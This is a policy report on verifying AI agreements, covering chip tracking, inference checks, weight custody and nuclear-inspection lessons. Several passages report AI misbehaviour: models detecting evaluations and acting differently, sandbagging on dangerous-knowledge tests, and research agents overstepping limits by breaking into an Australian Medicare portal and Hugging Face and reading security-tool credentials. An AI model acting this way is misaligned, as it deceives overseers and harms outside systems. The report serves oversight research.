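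In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The trade groups also wanted proof that tracking works at global scale before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can prove that without first deploying tracking globally.

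Meanwhile, Nvidia has been making its own tracking software compulsory for more customers. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips' health. It sends readings to Nvidia's cloud but can't change how the chips work. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, estimates the chips' location from these readings and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In November 2026, Nvidia was reported to be requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

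Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is around 1% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count. The software can attest to the integrity of Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not of Hopper, the H100's generation. Nvidia will also keep sending people to check chips' locations, which suggests that it doesn't think the software is enough.

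The US government has separately tightened its rules on who can use exported chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department said on 17 November it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. These rules address the gap that location checks leave, but they rely on licences and customer records, not on evidence from the chips about who is using them.

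### Why China suspects the same features

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such functions, and repeated the denial in December when it announced the optional software.

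Nvidia's denial is consistent with its later tracking requirements, because customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves and nothing in the hardware forces a chip to report. But Chinese officials can't confirm the denial without access to the full design, and the proposals in Congress gave them cause to worry about future chips. According to Free Times, China still cites the episode as a reason to doubt Western verification technology.

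American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese chips, and those doubts will probably matter more over time. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a growing share of the chips there will probably be Chinese designs. A verifier using on-chip reports would then depend on firmware, certificates and keys from companies under Beijing's authority.

### Hardware that both sides could examine

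Baker and colleagues propose that engineers develop open designs for the security parts of a chip and that leading chipmakers then adopt them. Experts from every country could examine the designs, but each side would also need to confirm that finished chips match them. Inspectors could pick chips at random, scan their internal layout and compare it with the design. Baker and colleagues list making that comparison reliably as an open research problem.

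Inspectors could need to scan fairly few chips. If a government secretly altered 29,000 chips in a stock of a million (2.9%), scanning 100 random chips would give a 95% chance of finding an altered one, by the sampling formula used earlier and assuming the scan always recognised the alteration. Detailed scanning usually destroys the chip, so at $30,000 each the sample would cost $3 million, which is cheap for a treaty. However, the inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves, and a government that altered only 1,000 would probably escape detection in a sample of 100 chips.

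A smaller device would be easier to examine than a whole AI chip. One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), pairs each chip with a secure processor inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

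Limiting communication can restrict training without anyone reading the operator's data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the much larger quantities of data that chips exchange in training. A group of 128 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP alone. It could still reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months, so a halt would need smaller groups or further checks.

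New on-chip features would take longer to have an effect, because owners would have to replace their old chips. If the computing power sold keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and nobody scraps anything, chips made before the change would provide 40% of the world's total after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Even as their share fell, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that exist today would remain, and a secret project might need only 29,000 of them. Governments would therefore have to register the old chips and then enclose, closely watch or destroy them.

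### What the chips can establish without outside equipment

On-chip evidence can be useful by itself for export control, because the verifier is on the same side as the chip's maker and most smugglers are traders without the resources of a national laboratory. A location check that made diversion slower and more expensive would be worthwhile even if it missed some chips. A customer can also use attestation to check which software a cloud company is running, provided that both trust the chip's maker and the company keeps intruders away from the servers.

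An agreement between rival states would also need equipment outside the chips. The attacks of 2025 depended on physical access, so the most valuable addition would be a sealed enclosure and a camera to reveal whether anyone had opened the server. A network tap or power meter could also expose a false report. If a chip's signed log showed it idle for a week while the meter showed it drawing full power, inspectors would have a reason to visit even if the signature was valid. These devices would need to come from a different supplier than the chips, so that the same government couldn't falsify both sets of readings.

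Outside equipment can't make up for chips missing from the register. A secret data centre could use older chips with no reporting features, or new ones that a factory never declared, and neither kind would send the verifier anything.

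## Whether supervision can follow a model into use

A model is easiest to supervise while its developer is training it. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips and several months, usually at one site. The finished weights fit on a few disk drives and can run elsewhere on far fewer chips. Developers also keep changing models after testing them, by training them further, connecting them to the internet, and adjusting the software that screens their answers. Developers use some models only for their own research and never release them to the public.

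If an agreement required tests before deployment, a supervisor would have to check three claims:

1. The model in use is the one that passed the tests.
2. It runs only in permitted places and with the required safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons.
3. The tests were good enough to reveal what the model can do and how it will behave.

### Checking which model gave an answer

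A verifier could take a hash of the weights during testing and compare it with a hash of the weights on the chips that serve customers. But developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and even a tiny change produces a different hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a tamper-proof record of every change, so a verifier could confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The parties would still have to agree on how big a change requires a new test.

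The verifier can also check the answers themselves. A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed, weights and settings should get the same tokens. Rounding differences between chips prevent a perfect match. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, therefore measure the size of each disagreement:

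gap = verifier's highest total − verifier's total for the token the provider chose.

Suppose the verifier's best token is "bank", with a total of 12.31, but the provider's answer has "lender". If the verifier's total for "lender" is 12.30, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it is 9.80, the gap is 2.51, which suggests the provider used a different model or setting. A single odd token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the average from honest runs.

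Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Honest providers and verifiers chose the same token more than 98% of the time. When the provider secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each, the test needed only 300 tokens to score above 0.999 at telling the difference, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A subtler change, which reduced the precision of the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With a mixture of chip types, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes to one of the models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

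A completely different model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy. A version with a little extra training on dangerous material might be harder to detect, but the experiments didn't include one.

This method requires the weights, so under an agreement the comparison would have to happen in an isolated auditing room like Cankaya's. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit a provider without handing over the weights. The provider commits to a model in advance. An auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and demands proof of how far the answers differed from what that model should have produced.

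In experiments, the method flagged 42–99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3–10.3% of answers from a less precise version of the correct model. None of the thousands of honest answers tested raised a false alarm. The claimed false-alarm rate, below one in 100,000, is a statistical extrapolation, since measuring a rate that low would take far more tests.

Low detection rates can be good enough if the provider cheats often. Suppose it uses the substitute for 10% of answers and the method flags 42% of those. The chance of at least one flag in 100 audits is

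1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.42)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

If only one answer in 10,000 came from the substitute, even 3,000 audits would have just a 12% chance of exposing it.

Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money, for instance by selling a cheap model as an expensive one. A government hiding a dangerous model would have other motives, and it wouldn't let anonymous customers query that model. The prototype also produced its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor, and the TEE.fail attack undermined this type of protection in 2025. For now, the method is better suited to protecting customers than to verifying a treaty.

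### Keeping the weights in a few places

According to Scher and Thiergart, controlling how people use a model requires that the verifier know about every running copy and that every copy have the required safeguards. They think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a small number of monitored sites, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from taking a copy out. Filters at those sites could then check all requests and answers, and the verifier could rerun the filters on a sample to confirm that they were working.

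Another option is to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can use them, but someone might extract the keys. A more speculative idea is to run one essential layer of the model at a monitored site, so that copies elsewhere couldn't work without it. That would fail if the developer could reproduce the missing layer.

A secure site still has to send out answers, and an intruder who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses checks like those in DiFR to limit this. At a site with enough outgoing traffic to leak a one-terabyte model's weights in about a day, an undetected leak would take more than 200 days with the checks. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (conference paper, 2026) applies a similar idea to the results of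 undeclared work. The better a permitted calculation predicts a data centre's output, the less room there is to hide anything else in that output.

A delay of 200 days is useful if the developer will soon replace the model. But a single stolen copy ends custody permanently, and running it takes little equipment. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it could run the model. That limit is meant to slow training and would do little to stop anyone from using a stolen model.

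#### Models with public weights

Nobody can keep custody of a model once its developer publishes the weights. Users can run it privately and remove its safeguards with further training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, guarding a new model's weights would keep its abilities out of open models for only about four months, unless the agreement also restricted the publication of weights.

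The restriction would have to cover every country able to train such a model. Under a halt, no open models more capable than the existing ones should appear, although the existing ones would stay in use. Under a supervised pace, publishing the weights would be the only irreversible form of deployment, so it would make sense to require the strictest tests before it. Four months could still give defenders time to fix security flaws.

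Small models can also run outside data centres. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for mobile devices, particularly weapons, to face severe political obstacles. An army is unlikely to let a rival inspect the software in its drones.

### Whether the tests were valid

A verifier could confirm that the right model took the right test and still learn little about how dangerous it is. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified test score does not show whether the rule addresses the original concern. Evaluators may also lack the time, access or techniques to bring out a model's full abilities. The developer might train the model to do badly on the test, or the model might detect the test and behave differently.

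Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions against their instructions when they believed they were being tested. In August 2026, METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their evaluation was scored.

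Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 1,000 tests, evaluators would almost certainly see some misbehaviour. If it recognised 900, only the other 100 would be informative, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Hidden abilities are a similar problem. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. A little further training on good examples is a partial remedy. Greenblatt and colleagues found the same year that it often restored abilities that researchers had deliberately locked away. Evaluators who can only ask questions can't use this method, and a government that lets a rival retrain its best model takes a much bigger security risk. Scher and Thiergart suggest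 that the two sides might jointly build an AI evaluator to do the work and report only the result. They also warn that, for sufficiently advanced AI, it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out a model's full abilities.

Governments could look for evidence outside the test. If a country's companies suddenly automated much more work than its declared models could do, the country would probably be using an undeclared, more capable model. Scher and Thiergart note that this method would be least likely to expose models used for AI research or hacking, two of the uses that would worry a rival most.

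### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems at least twice in the summer of 2026. On 18 June, an agent researching public medical spending bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Three weeks later, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) covers the start of the attack's timeline, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) covers the rest.

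| | Australian portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First known action | 18 June | 9 July |
| The victim noticed | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 13 July, when it cut off access |
| OpenAI realised what had happened | Mid-August | 20 July |
| OpenAI told the victim | 10 September | 20 July |

Hugging Face caught the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask if it was affected, without knowing that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later, while trying to cancel stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys.

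Nobody in Australia noticed the June breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then took nearly four weeks to email a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency told Australia's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

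#### What outside monitoring would have caught

Checking which model gave an answer would have caught neither breach, because nobody had swapped the models. Supervision of released products would also have missed both. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the model in the Australian case as a research model. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that only a few OpenAI staff used, according to CyberScoop. To catch such breaches, supervision would have to start before release.

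Network taps would have kept a record of the traffic, but random checks are poor at finding rare events. The Hugging Face attack involved about 17,600 actions. If each took up one of 100 million recorded segments, 3,000 random checks would have a 41% chance of sampling at least one. For a breach of 100 actions, the chance would be 0.3%. If a check did sample one, recomputation would only confirm that the declared model had produced the action, and someone would still have to judge whether it was allowed.

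In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If those guardrails had covered the research agents on 9 July, and staff had acted on the alarm, OpenAI could have stopped the agents two days before they entered Hugging Face's main systems. The company reached that conclusion with hindsight, but it suggests that internal models should run behind the same safeguards as public ones, and that a supervisor should check that they do.

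The supervisor's equipment would need to be separate from the developer's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Outside investigators would also need to choose which dates to examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7–13 July, and that period excludes the Australian breach.

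A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. Under a 72-hour rule like the one in the FRONTIER Act, Australia would have heard in mid-August instead of on 10 September. That is still about two months after the breach, because the 72 hours begin only when the company discovers it. Evaluators embedded in the company might have shortened the time to discovery, but only if they had access to logs of internal training and testing.

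### The nearest existing powers

The European Commission has the broadest existing powers over models in use. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

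The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act apply to American and Chinese companies that want to sell in Europe, but they come from European law, not from an agreement with those companies' governments. The Act excludes military and national security uses, and generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. It doesn't give the Commission network taps or a register of chips to help it find undeclared models. A company could also leave the European market and keep running its model elsewhere.

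The United States used a much blunter power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter extending export controls to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

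The order shows how quickly a government can stop the use of a model when one company controls access to it. But its purpose was to keep foreigners from using the models, and it set no safety standard that other countries could check or adopt. The government hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined its legal basis. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use export law to control the mere use of a model. A similar order could not have suspended a model with public weights, because no company could have switched off the copies.

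## What remote monitoring achieved in nuclear arms control

Governments have used instruments and inspectors to check on each other's nuclear programmes for more than half a century. This record is the best evidence of how remote supervision works when the supervised state may have something to hide, although uranium and missiles differ from computation in important ways.

### Seals, cameras and sensors

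The IAEA uses checks called safeguards to verify that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

A state declares its nuclear material, inspectors measure it, and equipment monitors it until their next visit. For example, an inspector might close a cask of used reactor fuel with an electronic seal, which sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records any break. Cameras film the storage room, and radiation detectors record material entering or leaving. If the records show no disturbance, the inspector can rely on the last measurement instead of opening the cask. The IAEA calls such an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

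In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission. It also has about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. The equipment encrypts its data and either transmits it to the IAEA or stores it for an inspector to review on site. In the year to June 2025 these systems failed in fewer than one in 1,000 uses.

Remote monitoring has not replaced inspectors' visits. The number of facilities sending data rose from 148 in 2021 to 165 in 2023, about 12% of the sites under safeguards. Over the same period, the time inspectors spent in the field fell by only 2%, to 14,302 days.

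Remote monitoring equipment is most valuable when inspectors can't travel. The IAEA says it has played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has restricted access. But it works only if whoever controls the site leaves it running.

The IAEA's whole safeguards system had a budget of about €190 million in 2023, including voluntary contributions. That is less than the price of 10,000 H100s. Madden reports in *Viewpoint* that the IAEA's head of safeguards considers its work more financially strained than ever.

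### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. In 2023 the IAEA had 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards.

The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

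Inspectors look for missing material by comparing what should be at a plant with what they find:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also monitors what happens inside such plants. At a fuel plant under construction in Japan, for instance, it plans to rely extensively on unattended instruments that transmit their data. Compute accounting at large data centres has the same weakness as plutonium accounting.

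### Programmes that inspectors missed

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found none missing. After the war they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting. The checks on declared material had worked, but nobody was looking for undeclared activity. Inspectors also missed the plant Iran was building at Natanz until an Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002. They learned of a Syrian reactor only after Israel bombed it in 2007.

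Inspectors did better in North Korea in 1992 because they had access to radioactive material. Samples of it suggested that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

After Iraq, the IAEA began swabbing surfaces for microscopic particles and used more satellite images, trade data and intelligence from governments. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force. For states without one, the IAEA concludes only that declared material has remained in peaceful use.

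With the protocol, the agency can eventually conclude that *all* of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, but this takes a lot of evidence. The European Union counted 75 states for which the agency had reached that conclusion and 63 that had the protocol but were still under evaluation.

The IAEA also began to plan inspections around the ways a particular state could obtain material for a bomb. It does more checks on routes that would take two years or less, or that involve more sensitive material. But counting declared material remains the core of the system, as the IAEA (2014) emphasised when it explained the change.

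These reforms made it easier to find undeclared work. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) refers to undeclared locations in Iran where the IAEA had detected nuclear material. Swabs can reveal such work years later, but only if inspectors can reach the site.

### What happened when Iran ended access

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other powers barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67%, far below the 90% or so needed for a bomb. The IAEA installed an online enrichment monitor on the pipes at Natanz. A detector measured gamma rays from uranium-235, while pressure and temperature sensors showed how much gas was in the pipe. These readings gave the enrichment level continuously. Inspectors had previously sent samples to a laboratory and waited weeks for results.

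In July 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement, Iran exceeded the limit. The IAEA confirmed this within about a day. The episode shows that the monitoring was quick and accurate, but not that it could detect a concealed violation, because Iran had announced what it was doing.

Iran then reduced the IAEA's access in stages. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) recounts that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and kept the recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras and the enrichment monitor at Natanz. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* describes a deal under which the agency put some cameras back. But cameras installed later couldn't show how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran had built while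 the agency had no footage.

Inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites. They knew before the attack that Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That is enough for

440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

The agency aims to detect the diversion of such material within a month. By November 2026, it had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months. It didn't know where the uranium was and couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

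The agency knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency knows neither the plant's exact location nor whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. Another war began in February 2026. The only site inspectors have visited in recent months is the Bushehr power station, in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran says it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover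 for military strikes.

### A sensor network that needs no access to the test site

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because several countries whose approval it needs, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Its organisation in Vienna has nevertheless completed more than 300 of the 337 facilities in a planned worldwide monitoring network. The plan calls for 16 laboratories and 321 stations, of which 170 are seismic, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Some of the air-sampling stations also measure radioactive gases.

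The network recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, with magnitudes from 4.1 to 6.1. The 2006 explosion was smaller than a kiloton, but more than 20 seismic stations detected it. Seismic waves can identify an explosion, but radioactive gas is the clearest evidence that it was nuclear. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of xenon, a gas that escapes from nuclear explosions. The network found no xenon after the 2009 test, and after the 2013 test it took 55 days for the gas to appear at a station in Japan.

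North Korea wanted the world to know about these tests, so the results are better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of its ability to detect a test that a state is trying to hide. The United States has accused Russia of carrying out very small tests, which the network can't reliably confirm or rule out.

Seismic waves and drifting gas cross borders whether or not a government cooperates. Georgia Tech explains that after North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, outsiders could still learn about its weapons programme from satellites, airborne particles and seismic readings. AI training produces no comparable signal, since the heat that satellites can detect doesn't show what the chips are computing.

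### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations. Inspections also created opportunities for spying.

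Science couldn't settle how many inspections were enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose instruments leave 70 tremors a year unexplained, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 4% chance of reaching the test, and seven would have a 10% chance. If ten of the 70 tremors were secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 37% and 68%. Seven inspections are better than three, but a government would still have to decide whether a 68% chance is good enough.

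The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. Seismology has improved greatly since then, but in 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying a complete ban, partly because of doubts about verification. Better instruments had reduced the uncertainty, but there was still no agreement on how much was tolerable.

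An AI agreement would require the same judgement. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. He calls this a weaker bargain than a limit, but useful because it would make surprises less harmful. Governments might accept imperfect detection more readily if they relied on it for warning rather than to keep a rival's AI below a fixed level.

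### Counting missiles under New START

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It shows that rivals can inspect some of each other's most sensitive equipment. The two sides exchanged detailed lists of their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. By early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

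Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide the design. If a country had misreported 10% of its missiles, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one false count, and fifty checks over five years would have a 99.5% chance. Cankaya and others want to use the same sampling principle in data centres.

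The system produced disputes but no finding of a major breach of the limits. Russia, for example, complained that it couldn't confirm the United States had permanently converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers to non-nuclear use.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Later that year the United States stopped sharing its own data in response. The State Department had previously found Russia in compliance with the warhead limit, but for 2023 it could say only that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit and might have gone slightly over. The United States could still use satellites and other intelligence to rule out a large build-up, but not a small one. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

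### A significant quantity of computation

An AI agreement could adapt the IAEA's two goals. The significant quantity would be the amount of computation that might produce a dangerous model, and the detection time would have to be shorter than the time needed to perform that computation.

Suppose governments set the quantity at 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the computation would take 2.9 million chip-days. A diverted cluster of 10,000 chips would need 292 days, so inspections every six months might be frequent enough. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 29 days, which is about the IAEA's goal for highly enriched uranium.

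The comparison will stop being valid within a few years if methods keep improving. The table is based on the assumption that efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years after the agreement | Computation that matters | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 292 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 97 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 days |

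The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades. Critics think they are too high, since a skilled designer could make a bomb with less material, but physics sets a minimum on the amount needed. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI. The supervisor would have to keep lowering its threshold, and inspect more often or continuously, to provide the same protection.

A bigger problem is that computation leaves no material behind. If inspectors lose track of a uranium stockpile, they may later find it, weigh it and work out how much is missing. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they can do the same work repeatedly. If monitoring of 100,000 H100s failed for a month, their owner could use them for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and inspectors who later counted the chips would find them all in place. Centrifuges leave uranium particles on nearby surfaces, but chips look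 the same after training a forbidden model. The owner could also have copied the weights elsewhere and deleted them from the site.

Surviving records might help an honest country show what its chips had done. In the early 1990s, the IAEA used old production records to check South Africa's account of the nuclear weapons it had dismantled. But South Africa was cooperating, and inspectors could compare the records with its remaining uranium. Inspectors at a data centre would have no such physical stock to compare with its logs. If the network taps had stopped working, they also couldn't compare the logs with hashes recorded at the time.

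### Which IAEA tools could work for AI

People often debate whether the world needs "an IAEA for AI". Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, asks the more practical question of which IAEA tools could be adapted. She presented the study at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It considers 24 tools and looks for counterparts that could apply to model development or compute. It judges feasibility by technical complexity, the need for international cooperation, who would be willing to use the tool, and how soon they could do so. Krawec discusses three in detail:

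| IAEA tool | Possible AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information about nuclear programmes | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the rules require | Extra disclosures by developers about incidents, audits and computing power | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

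The IAEA automatically collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material in a database twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database on AI development without permission from any government or company. Voluntary reporting would depend on AI companies' goodwill, although the threat of stricter laws might encourage it.

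Krawec rates hardware lists low because no international body has the authority to demand them. A government could require them from companies in its own country, so her rating reflects the lack of such a body more than a technical obstacle.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements of how easily the tools could be introduced, not of how well they would detect cheating. The hardware list is the closest counterpart to the material accounting at the core of IAEA safeguards, yet it gets the lowest rating. A public database would be much easier to build but would mostly contain what companies and governments chose to reveal. It could still provide important leads, since outside information exposed Natanz when routine inspections had not. Krawec recommends combining public information, voluntary disclosures and independent checks, so that each can corroborate the others.

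### Which lessons apply to AI

The nuclear record supports using seals, cameras and random inspections on declared chips. These methods work on any valuable object that stays in a known place, and a verifier doesn't have to understand what a chip is computing to notice that someone has moved it. The record also gives some reason to think that rivals could share the work of verification. The IAEA's network of laboratories for analysing samples includes some in the United States, Russia and China. Similarly, Cankaya's proposed auditing room would accept a result only if computers trusted by different parties agreed.

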